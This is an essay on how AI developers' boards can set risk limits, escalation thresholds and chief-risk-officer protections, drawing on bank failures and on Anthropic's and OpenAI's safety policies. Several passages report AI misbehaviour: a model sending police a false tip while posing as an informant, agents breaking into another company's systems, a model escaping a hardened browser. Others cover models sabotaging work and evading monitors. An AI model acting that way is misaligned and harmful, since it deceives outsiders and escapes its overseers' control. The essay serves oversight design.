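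Developers have already written part of such a statement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve published frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most center on capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon with catastrophic potential.

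In banking terms, a framework like this names the types of risk and attaches conditions to them, but it usually doesn't state how much risk the company will accept. Directors judging a safeguard therefore have nothing to compare the remaining risk with.

Campos and colleagues use two kinds of indicator to connect the risk a company will accept to things its staff can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a proxy for protection, such as how often users get past the model's safeguards. The developer sets them in pairs, so that a given level of danger requires a given level of protection. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must have level 3 security on a published scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer cannot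 provide the required protection, it must stop development until it can.

The accepted risk, the danger and the protection are tied together, so a board that fixes any two has fixed the third. A simple model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that 20 groups a year seriously try to use a developer's model to make a biological weapon. Then, for small risks:

yearly risk ≈ 20 × (share of groups that get past the safeguards) × (chance that the model's help lets such a group succeed)

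Suppose also that the board accepts a risk of 0.1% a year from this pathway. The table gives the weakest safeguards that would keep the risk within that limit. The last column shows how many independent test attacks must all fail before the staff can be 95% confident that the safeguards are at least that strong.

| Chance that a group with the model's help succeeds | Largest share of groups that may get past the safeguards | Test attacks that must all fail |
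|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 59 |
| 0.25% | 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 598 |

A model that is ten times as dangerous needs safeguards that fail a tenth as often, and showing that they do takes about ten times as much testing. A company that can run 60 careful test attacks but not 600 reaches its capacity well before the bottom row, even if its safeguards are in fact good enough. Its directors should know this before training starts, when the plan is still easy to change. Campos and colleagues likewise want developers to do most of this work before the final training run.

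The middle term is the weak point because it rests on specialists' judgment. Test scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified its tests in advance and aimed for a sixfold buffer in computing power between the model under test and the danger point. In October 2024 the company dropped both, explaining that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Those are fair reasons to let staff change the tests, but the board can still hold the accepted risk fixed and ask staff to show how each new test helps keep the company within it.

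### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. It committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk to an acceptable level. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI.

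Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its policy now has one column for what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first column includes its existing protections against amateurs seeking biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model, which Anthropic had earlier planned to achieve on its own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to carrying out the second column alone.

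The reason it gives is a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately produce a result that none of them wants. Total risk depends on all the developers. If a careful one stops while the others continue, the public still faces the others' models, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer also loses its place at the frontier and the chance to study the most advanced models and influence policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

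The old promise was also looser than many people believed. Its first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and the second extended this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the text, though readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

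Another argument for the change is that it makes it easier for the company to be honest. Under the old policy, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, partly because they would rather have a company admit its constraints than make promises it won't keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months with an overall assessment of the danger.

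The timing of the rewrite deserves a director's attention. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company decided on February 10 that its newest model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have required the company to publish a case that its models' own misbehavior was under control. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, which a model meets by roughly doubling the pace of AI progress.

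Anthropic made the change publicly and gave its reasons. It had also begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. But directors in this position, like JPMorgan's, still need to see the risk measured the old way. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that by November the company had declared even the higher threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

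### The trouble with marginal risk

The collective action argument leads to the idea of marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. If terrorists can already get dangerous help from four other models, a fifth may make little difference. Anthropic's policy allows this reasoning, but the company must acknowledge when the absolute risk is high, publish how its abilities and safeguards compare with competitors', and get the board's explicit approval when this reasoning plays a major part in a decision.

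The measure can leave out most of the risk that developers create together. In another invented example, one poorly guarded model creates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and each further model adds 0.1 percentage points, so five developers with one model each create a yearly risk of 1.4%. Each developer compares itself with the other four and accurately reports that it adds 0.1 points. The five reports add up to 0.5 points, leaving 0.9 points unreported. If every developer proceeds because it adds so little, the whole 1.4% remains.

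Marginal risk measures what would change if this one company stopped, which directors need to know before they decide on a pause. But it is a poor basis for a limit, because the limit rises whenever a competitor behaves worse. The Financial Stability Board anticipated this problem for banks, saying that they may look at their peers' practices when they set limits but should not base the limits strictly on comparison with them.

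Anthropic's policy contains promises tied to competitors. If the company has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards. Mowshowitz noticed that neither promise covers the case he thinks most likely, in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. He assumes that the company would go ahead. The current text says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the promises don't cover. He also objects that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument for safety is strong.

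Chris Painter, METR's director, welcomed the risk reports but worried about a subtler problem, a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Under the old policy, the company would have had to say on a particular day that a model had crossed the line, and that would have raised an alarm. Now danger can grow in small steps that each look reasonable beside the last. If the reported risk rose 20% from each report to the next, an increase that managers could probably explain away, it would nearly triple in six reports (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). At Anthropic's reporting pace, that would take between 18 months and three years.

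The collective action argument is a good reason for a board not to promise to stop regardless of what competitors do, but it doesn't justify leaving unwritten how much risk the company will accept, or letting that level drift. The board can set a ceiling and decide separately whether to exceed it, so that directors who choose to keep up with a reckless competitor have to vote for that openly.

### A one-page statement

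The following statement is for an invented developer with two threat pathways. All its numbers are illustrative, and a real board might find them too high.

> The board approved this statement before it set the year's release schedule. The company will risk its money, its market position and its launch dates, but it accepts at most a 0.25% chance in any year that its models cause or enable an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The board allocates 0.1% to biological weapons and 0.1% to sabotage by the company's own models, and reserves the other 0.05% for pathways nobody has identified.

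| | Help with a biological weapon | Sabotage by the company's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The company will never publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such a weapon. | No model may change or approve the tests and monitoring that staff use to judge it or its successors. |
| Condition | The company may sell access to such a model only while filters block dangerous answers and outside specialists have tested the filters on that version. | Models may write training code only while the company logs everything they do and a person approves each training run. |
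| Limit | Sixty outside teams each spend two weeks trying to get past the filters. If any team succeeds, the company holds the release. | Staff plant 100 disguised acts of sabotage a month. If monitors miss more than five after 24 hours, models stop writing training code. |

> Competitors' conduct does not change these limits. Directors who want to use it to justify exceeding a limit must first record the company's own risk, then vote for an exception that names the model and expires after 90 days. The CRO compares each new reading with the previous one and with the one from the day the board approved this statement. When staff replace a test, they also run the old one for the next two releases.

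The refusals cover acts that the company could not undo or could not check afterwards. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who has them can strip out the safeguards. A model that could edit its own tests would make every other figure on the page unreliable. Because the refusals don't depend on probabilities, they still hold if the specialists' estimates are wrong.

The figure of 60 teams is rounded up from 59, in the first row of the earlier table. It is enough only while specialists put a group's chance of success with the model's help at 0.1% or less. If the next model raises that chance to 0.25%, the company needs 149 teams, and a board that still required only 60 would be accepting more risk without noticing. Even if no team succeeds, the test shows only what those teams could do in two weeks, and real attackers may have longer.

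The sabotage limit has a weaker foundation. No calculation connects missing five of 100 planted acts of sabotage with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and a capable model might hide sabotage better than the staff who plant the tests. Directors can use the figure to see whether monitoring has got worse, but not whether it is good enough. The CRO should state this limitation beside the number, or it will give directors the same false sense of control that the bankers had.

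Even a ceiling of 0.25% a year adds up across the industry. If six developers each accepted that much risk and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them would cause or enable such an event within ten years would be about 14%. No single board is in a position to accept that combined risk, so a regulator would have to decide whether it is acceptable.

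## Setting thresholds that force a matter up to the board

An escalation threshold is a preset level or event that obliges staff to take a matter to a named higher authority within a set time. The sample statement requires the company to hold a release if any outside team gets past its filters. Suppose a team does so three weeks before launch. Without an escalation threshold, the head of testing could tell the CRO that day or first spend two weeks checking whether the team had broken the rules of the exercise.

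### What an escalation rule contains

A working rule includes a trigger, an owner, a deadline and an authority who receives the notice. The trigger should be something staff can observe without much argument, such as "a team obtained a banned answer". Staff could debate a trigger like "the safeguards look inadequate" until after the launch. The owner is one named person who must send the notice, with a deputy for absences. The deadline should run from the moment anyone first sees the result, because starting it at confirmation gives staff a reason to delay confirming. The authority should also be a named person, such as the chair of the risk committee, because a board that meets every two months may not see a notice for weeks.

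The other two parts, the waiver and the record, apply once people know about the breach. A waiver is permission to continue despite the breach, and the person who grants it should not be the one whose launch depends on it. The record lists the reading, the times, the names, the decision and any objections. Staff should write it before the company acts on the decision, so that internal audit can later compare what people knew with what they did.

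### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies and their investors deposited money, most of it uninsured. The bank put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Uninsured depositors are also quick to withdraw their money from a bank they doubt.

SVB's staff measured this danger in two ways. Their earnings measure estimated how a change in rates would affect interest income, generally over the next year. Their value measure, which bankers call economic value of equity, estimated how the change would affect the present value of everything the bank owned minus everything it owed. The earnings measure showed a gain from higher rates, while the value measure showed a loss. The board's risk appetite statement included only the earnings measure, and only for a gradual fall in rates, according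 to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of the failure.

The bank broke its own limits on the value measure on and off from 2017, and for most of the time between September 2020 and October 2022. Staff told the board's risk committee, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew. The bank's policy did not require reports on prolonged breaches. An internal report from late 2021 recorded the breach, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, but supervisors issued no formal finding on interest rates until November 2022.

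In April 2022, with rates rising fast, the bank changed its model to assume that depositors would leave their money in place for longer, which made the deposits look like a better match for long-term bonds. To illustrate the effect, suppose another bank has $180 billion of deposits and $200 billion of assets that lose 4% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point. If staff assume that deposits stay for about two years, the same rise cuts the present value of what the bank owes depositors by about 2%. The bank loses $8 billion on its assets and gains $3.6 billion on its deposits, a net loss of $4.4 billion. If staff assume three years, the gain is $5.4 billion and the net loss is $2.6 billion. The second assumption brings the bank under a $3 billion limit, although its assets and deposits haven't changed.

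The reviewers found SVB's actual change poorly supported, because many of the deposits were recent and depositors tend to leave sooner when rates rise. The bank was soon over its limits again. Its managers worried more that falling rates would hurt earnings. In March 2022 they began taking profits on hedges, contracts that would have protected the bank's income against higher rates, and by July they had removed them all.

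The bank also lost its CRO that spring. Its chief executive had indicated in February that he would replace Laura Izurieta, who stepped down on April 29, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). The search for a successor lasted until December, and a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the function until then. Federal rules required an experienced CRO, but supervisors did not cite the bank, because it was looking for one. The vacancy probably mattered less than its timing suggests, because supervisors and the bank had both concluded that Izurieta lacked the experience for a bank of that size, and the breaches had begun about five years earlier. But while the post was empty, no single executive was responsible for warning the directors, and the bank changed its assumptions again.

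The second change concerned cash. From July 2022, the bank had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals in its own stress test. It failed the test repeatedly and was about $18 billion short at the end of August. In October, managers revised their assumptions about loan commitments and payments within the day, which cut the requirement by about $13 billion. Managers called the 30-day shortfall "operational".

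The board received its first substantial briefing on the year's deposit losses in November. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

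Earlier escalation might not have saved the bank. The reviewers thought the board had put short-term profit first, and executives' pay depended on earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk. Still, the directors had little reason to ask managers to keep the hedges when the only measure in their statement showed the bank gaining from higher rates.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Its swaps with Credit Suisse paid it when particular shares rose and required it to pay the bank when they fell. Archegos posted collateral, called margin, in case it could not pay. In 2019 the bank cut the standard margin on these swaps to 7.5%, from an average of 20%, because Archegos's bets then partly offset one another. By September 2020 most were bets on rising prices, and the average margin had fallen to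 5.9%.

Credit Suisse had two limits on its Archegos account. One capped potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of cases. The other capped the scenario measure, an estimate of the loss in a sharp market fall. The figures below come from the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), the findings of a special committee of its directors.

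| Date | Reading | Limit | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure above $200 million | $20 million | Asked the business whether the margin was adequate; it said yes |
| July 22, 2020 | Scenario loss of $828 million | $250 million | Discussed stricter margin rules, which never took effect |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure just under $530 million | $20 million | Agreed to use a milder scenario |
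| September 1, 2020 | Scenario loss of nearly $500 million, even in the milder scenario | $250 million | Sent the case to a new oversight committee |
| Early 2021 | Client's credit rating downgraded | Raised to $50 million and $500 million | Asked for $750 million more margin and accepted $500 million, largely money the bank already held |
| March 8, 2021 | Scenario loss of $1.46 billion (January's figure) | $500 million | Planned to ask for $250 million if talks stalled |

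Credit Suisse had created the oversight committee in response to the March 2020 default of another fund, Malachite, which cost the bank $214 million. At its first meeting, in September, the committee set no deadline for ending Archegos's breaches, and it did not discuss the fund again for more than five months. By then Archegos's positions at the bank had reached $21 billion, four times those of the next largest client in that business. The committee wanted Archegos on stricter margin rules within a couple of weeks, which would have required about $1.3 billion more in margin. It set $250 million as the fallback. Between March 11 and 19, 2021, the bank instead paid Archegos $2.4 billion in margin that the fund had asked to withdraw.

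Shares in Archegos's largest holding, ViacomCBS, fell sharply from March 22. Two days later Archegos told Credit Suisse it could not meet the next day's demand for more than $2.5 billion. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos that evening. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, more than 300 times the $17.4 million of revenue it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

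### How a warning loses its force

SVB's managers twice made a breach look smaller by changing an assumption, much as JPMorgan's managers had done with VaR. At Credit Suisse, the business argued for replacing a scenario named "Severe Equity Crash" with one named "Bad Week", and the risk staff agreed. After the bank changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, many of the risk staff also stopped trusting the figure, so they discounted the breaches but left the limit in place. Their doubts may have been reasonable, but discounting breaches is harder to spot than changing a scenario, because anyone above them who saw the limit would have assumed that somebody was enforcing it. Staff who distrust a measure should have to say so, and obey the limit until they have a better measure.

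People also get used to breaches. Archegos was over its scenario limit almost every week from late July 2020, so a new breach gave no new information. A rule can correct for this by sending a breach to the full board once it has lasted a set number of days. If Credit Suisse and SVB had done this after 30 days, Credit Suisse's directors would have heard about Archegos in late August 2020, seven months before it defaulted. SVB's directors would have heard about their bank's breach by the autumn of 2020 at the latest, well over a year before rates began to rise.

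A waiver can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. In 2017 Credit Suisse excused Archegos from extra margin on lopsided bets, provided that the fund's combined portfolio never leaned more than 75% in one direction. When Archegos crossed that limit, the bank gave it time to adjust, once as long as five months. By the end of February 2020 the offsetting bets that had justified the waiver were gone, but the bank never brought back the extra margin. A waiver should therefore state the fact it depends on and expire on a fixed date, or sooner if that fact changes. Only someone more senior than the person who first granted it should be able to renew it.

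Finally, a warning can stop one level too low. SVB's reached a committee of the board but not the full board. At Credit Suisse, the oversight committee was supposed to take a case to the head of the investment bank only if its members could not agree. They agreed, so Archegos "was discussed, but it was not escalated," as the chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, said, according to Fortune (2021). The fund appeared once in the board's papers, among many other clients on page 47 of an appendix in December 2020. Risk committees were also seeing figures four to six weeks old.

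Credit Suisse may have had another way to alert its leaders to the Archegos risk. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* notes that US rules require a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on its risks. The bank's chief financial officer was also chief executive of the two units that held the Archegos trades, though it is unclear who was responsible for those reports. Directors are safer with a rule that sends a breach to the board once it reaches a set size or age, whether or not managers think it matters.

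### Three warnings at AI developers

OpenAI's safety framework has a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at this level for the first time in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. In testing, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI had already warned that the model might reach the level, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while strengthening safeguards.

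But the two-week pause in training happened because AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, while it tightened network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on August 28. A board that had set thresholds only for what models can do would have had no rule for an incident like this, where models had already done something harmful. OpenAI, whose board has a safety committee, did not say in the announcement when its directors learned of the incident, the pause or the Critical finding.

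In its February rewrite, Anthropic kept a threshold for AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects that doubling and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If more computing power and better methods together used to multiply a model's effective scale by nine each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

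In an early version of its share prospectus, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 9 it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but said this assessment was uncertain. The next day, Zinner reported, the company told investors that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The two November statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

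Counting an expected doubling is sensible, because a company that waits to observe one loses time it could have spent on safeguards. But it also makes the date of a breach a matter of judgment. Anthropic had revised the definition twice since February. The July version excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level or slows because other sources of progress are weakening. Anthropic said it wants to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

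Directors probably knew by July that the threshold needed attention, because the board must approve changes to the policy. Anthropic does not appear to have published when they learned of November's conclusion. A majority of directors must sign the registration statement for a share sale, but they usually authorize an executive to sign amendments for them, so the filing does not show when they learned of the conclusion. The policy requires the chief executive and the executive in charge of it to approve each risk report and then share it with the board "promptly", but sets no deadline in hours or days.

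In the third case, a small one, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages on July 18, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). It sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, posing as someone who might have information, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

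A threshold based on harm would not have sent the false tip to the board, even though it was the same kind of event as the Hugging Face break-in, an AI model acting on outsiders' systems without permission. The dates do not show how much of the 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed, and the company does not appear to have said when it told its directors. Under its policy, the board gets quarterly updates on reports that staff may have broken the policy, and prompt notice only of confirmed cases with a material safety risk. A false tip might fit neither category. Directors also need to know how quickly the company detects such actions, because a deadline for telling the board is of little use if staff take weeks to discover the event.

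### An example protocol

The protocol below is for the fictional developer with the one-page risk statement, and its numbers are illustrative. Crossing an amber threshold brings the problem to the CRO and one director while work continues. Crossing a red threshold stops the work and brings in the whole board.

| | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Specialists put a group's chance of success with the model's help above 0.05% | The estimate passes 0.1%, or any test team gets past the filters |
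| Sabotage by the company's own models | Monitors miss five of the month's 100 planted acts | Monitors miss six or more |
| Unauthorized action outside the company | A safeguard stops a model that attempts one | A model completes one, however harmless |
| Forecasts | Staff expect a model to reach red within 90 days | None |
| Who must hear, counted from the first sighting | CRO within 24 hours; chair of the risk committee within 72 | CRO within 4 hours; chief executive and chair of the risk committee within 12; full board within 48 |
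| What stops | Any loosening of the tests or safeguards involved | The release, or the activity that caused the breach |
| Who may grant a waiver | Nobody needs one, because work continues | The full board, by recorded vote, for at most 90 days |
| If the problem lasts | It becomes red after 30 days | The board meets every 30 days until staff have fixed it |

If a test team beats the filters at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the head of testing must tell the CRO by 6 p.m. The chief executive and the chair of the risk committee must be told by 2 a.m. on Wednesday, and the other directors by 2 p.m. on Thursday. The first notice can be three sentences long. Staff may withdraw it if they find a mistake, but they may not delay it to confirm the result. The chair and the chief executive must be told by the same deadline so that managers cannot settle the matter before a director knows about it.

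Software logs each step and sends the next notice if the owner misses a deadline. If the company has no chief risk officer, as was the case at Silicon Valley Bank for most of 2022, the notice goes straight to the chair. Every three months, someone simulates an unauthorized action without warning the people on duty, and the board learns how many hours passed before anyone noticed and how many more before the notice reached the chair.

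Red also has to be rare, and how often it occurs depends on where the company sets the threshold. Suppose monitors miss 3% of sabotage, and the company tests them each month with 100 planted acts. If red begins at six misses, chance alone would turn about 8% of months red, or roughly one false red a year. If the true miss rate rose to 8%, a single month's test would turn red about 82% of the time, and the chance of no red in two months would be about 3%. If red began at four misses instead, the company would catch the rise in the first month about 96% of the time, but it would also get about four false reds a year. Directors should see this comparison before they choose a threshold.

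The protocol also needs a rule for changing a test near a threshold. Once a reading reaches amber, staff must run the old and new methods side by side, as the risk statement requires for any replacement, and the worse result counts until the risk committee approves the switch. If the old method puts a group's chance of building the weapon at 0.12% and the new one at 0.07%, the model stays red and the committee asks for a written explanation of the difference. There may be a good reason for it. OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of its ability to write attacks, but worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws and published results from both. A test whose answers a model has already seen can exaggerate what the model can do, and a test on which models score 100% cannot show further improvement.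 A board should let staff retire either kind, but only after seeing how the replacement changes the result.

A change to the threshold's definition should follow the same rule. If staff redefine what counts as double the pace of progress, they should give the company's position under both the old and new definitions in at least the next two reports.

### Paying for a 90-day delay

Directors will hesitate to stop a release if they do not know what stopping costs. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposed that before a board approves a launch, it ask the chief financial officer to model how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, promises to customers, cash, forecasts given to investors, and pay. Sharma, who sits on an international committee on AI standards, treats 90 days as a stress test, not as the right length for every pause. He also wants the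 person responsible for any override, and the reasons for it, recorded before the release, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later".

Here is such an estimate for the invented developer, which takes in $15 billion a quarter.

| Effect of a 90-day delay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales the new model would have added (10% of quarterly revenue) | $1.5 billion |
| Existing customers who leave for a competitor (4%) | $0.6 billion |
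| Credits to customers who were promised the model | $0.1 billion |
| Extra testing and safeguards | $0.1 billion |
| Reserved computing power that the company can rent out | −$0.3 billion |
| Total cost | $2.0 billion |

The table leaves out the computing bill because the company pays it whether or not it launches. Managers who want to avoid a delay may include it anyway, which could easily double the total. They may also count all the lost sales as permanent, although some customers will buy the model three months later. But a competitor might use the 90 days to win customers who never return. The chief financial officer should give the board a range for the lost sales, because that is the largest and least certain number.

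Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. A delay costing $2 billion would have raised that loss to about $2.6 billion, which would have looked bad for a company about to sell shares. But it would have used about 1.5% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz reported the company had on hand. A company in that position could afford the pause and would mainly have to explain it to investors.

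The longer-term commitments are more worrying. Rijo put Anthropic's promised spending on computing at $895.4 billion, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A company that has promised this much depends on fast growth, and a delay that slowed its growth for years would cost far more than one lost quarter. The board has to consider this when managers bring it the computing contracts, because each contract that assumes an on-time launch makes later delays more expensive. Directors could require the right to postpone or resell some of the capacity, even at a higher price.

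Once the board knows what a delay would cost, it can calculate how much the delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer worth $500 billion has a model that could cause $5 trillion of harm. The $2 billion delay would break even if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, counting only shareholders' losses, or by 0.04 points (one chance in 2,500), counting the harm to everyone. Nobody can measure a change that small with confidence, and the calculation leaves out the benefits customers lose by waiting, which can include safety benefits. OpenAI, for instance, wants defenders to use Astra to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

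Before it approves the launch date, the board should set the $2 billion aside and decide how a delay would affect bonuses. If the board or the CRO orders a delay, the company should calculate bonuses for the launch team and the executives as if the model had shipped on time. Otherwise, a head of testing who sees a bad result knows that notifying the CRO could cost every colleague on the launch team money. Anyone who breaks the protocol should lose their bonus.

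## Deciding who reports to the board and who can stop a release

Under the sample protocol, the chief risk officer (CRO) is the first senior person to hear of a breach. The CRO must then tell directors something the chief executive may not want them to know, and the chief executive may control the CRO's pay and job. Bank regulators have detailed rules for this relationship, while AI developers have mostly written their own, looser ones.

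### How banks protect the chief risk officer

In the US, the chief risk officer (CRO) of a large bank holding company must report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Under the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), a section of Regulation YY, the CRO oversees company-wide risk limits and reports weaknesses and emerging risks to the committee. The CRO's pay must also be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks, so a bonus tied to trading profits would presumably not be allowed. The same dual-reporting rule applies to certain savings and loan holding companies (eCFR).

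The second reporting line would do little if the chief executive could dismiss the CRO without the board's approval. Under the OCC's heightened standards (2023), the board or its risk committee approves the head of risk's appointment, removal and annual pay. The head of risk sits one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board and its committees. Nobody who runs a business unit may oversee the risk staff.

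The standards also require risk staff to tell the chief executive and the board when their assessment differs significantly from a business unit's. They must tell the board or its risk committee if their assessment differs from the chief executive's, or if the chief executive ignores the risk framework or lets others ignore it. At an AI developer, the head of product might think a model offers little help with biological weapons while the CRO thinks it offers a lot. If the chief executive sided with the head of product, the CRO would have to tell the directors.

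The Basel Committee's 2015 principles say that the chief risk officer (CRO) should be able to meet the board or its risk committee without executive directors present. They also say that a bank should generally disclose a CRO's removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A board would do well to schedule a private session at every risk committee meeting, even if it lasts ten minutes, because a CRO who has to ask for one alerts the chief executive that something is wrong.

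Regulation YY also sets rules for the risk committee's membership. The chair must be independent, cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years, and cannot be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that period. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The committee must meet at least quarterly and keep full records, including its decisions on risk.

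These rules make sure that the directors hear about a serious disagreement and leave them to settle it, without giving the CRO a veto over a loan or a trade.

### Anthropic's chain of decisions

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent to a CRO under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026). This officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives reports that staff have broken the rules. The officer also interprets the policy when it is unclear. A bank would divide these jobs between its risk function and internal audit. The policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can dismiss them, and gives them no separate reporting line to a board committee.

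Specialists draft each of the company's regular risk reports, and other staff criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to train or release models. After that, they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.

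Sending the criticism to directors is a good rule. Directors at JPMorgan or Credit Suisse would have learned a great deal from the objections of their banks' own risk staff. But under this process, directors receive the criticism after the executives have decided. The policy also requires the company to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, but it doesn't require that directors see this analysis first.

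The order changes when marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report. The executives who write the report know best how much they relied on marginal risk, so in practice they may decide whether they need that approval. A simple fix would be to let any director or trustee declare that the argument depends on marginal risk. Sharma raised related questions about who ensures that the company gets required approvals before it proceeds, and how management, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement.

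Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of models, according to Sharma's account of the company's share prospectus. It is less clear whether the committee can stop a release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, had seen no "explicit mandate" that such decisions go to the board. The full board doesn't need a mandate to stop a release, because Delaware law already gives directors authority over the company's business. But to use that authority, the board would have to meet, know enough to object, and reach a majority.

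### Who elects Anthropic's directors

The trust has five seats, and its stock elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangement is meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, reports that the trust's directors have a majority of the authorized seats. Stokel-Walker put the number at four of seven, and Sharma noted that one of the trust's seats has additional approval requirements.

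The seven founders hold a different share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, that share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

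A body entitled to elect most of a board can still lack a majority of directors if it leaves a seat vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board on October 7, before the share sale. The trust had elected three directors and other shareholders had elected three. The seventh seat, which belonged to the trust, had been vacant since a director resigned in May. If the board had split along those lines over a release, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have gained a majority at any time by filling the seat.

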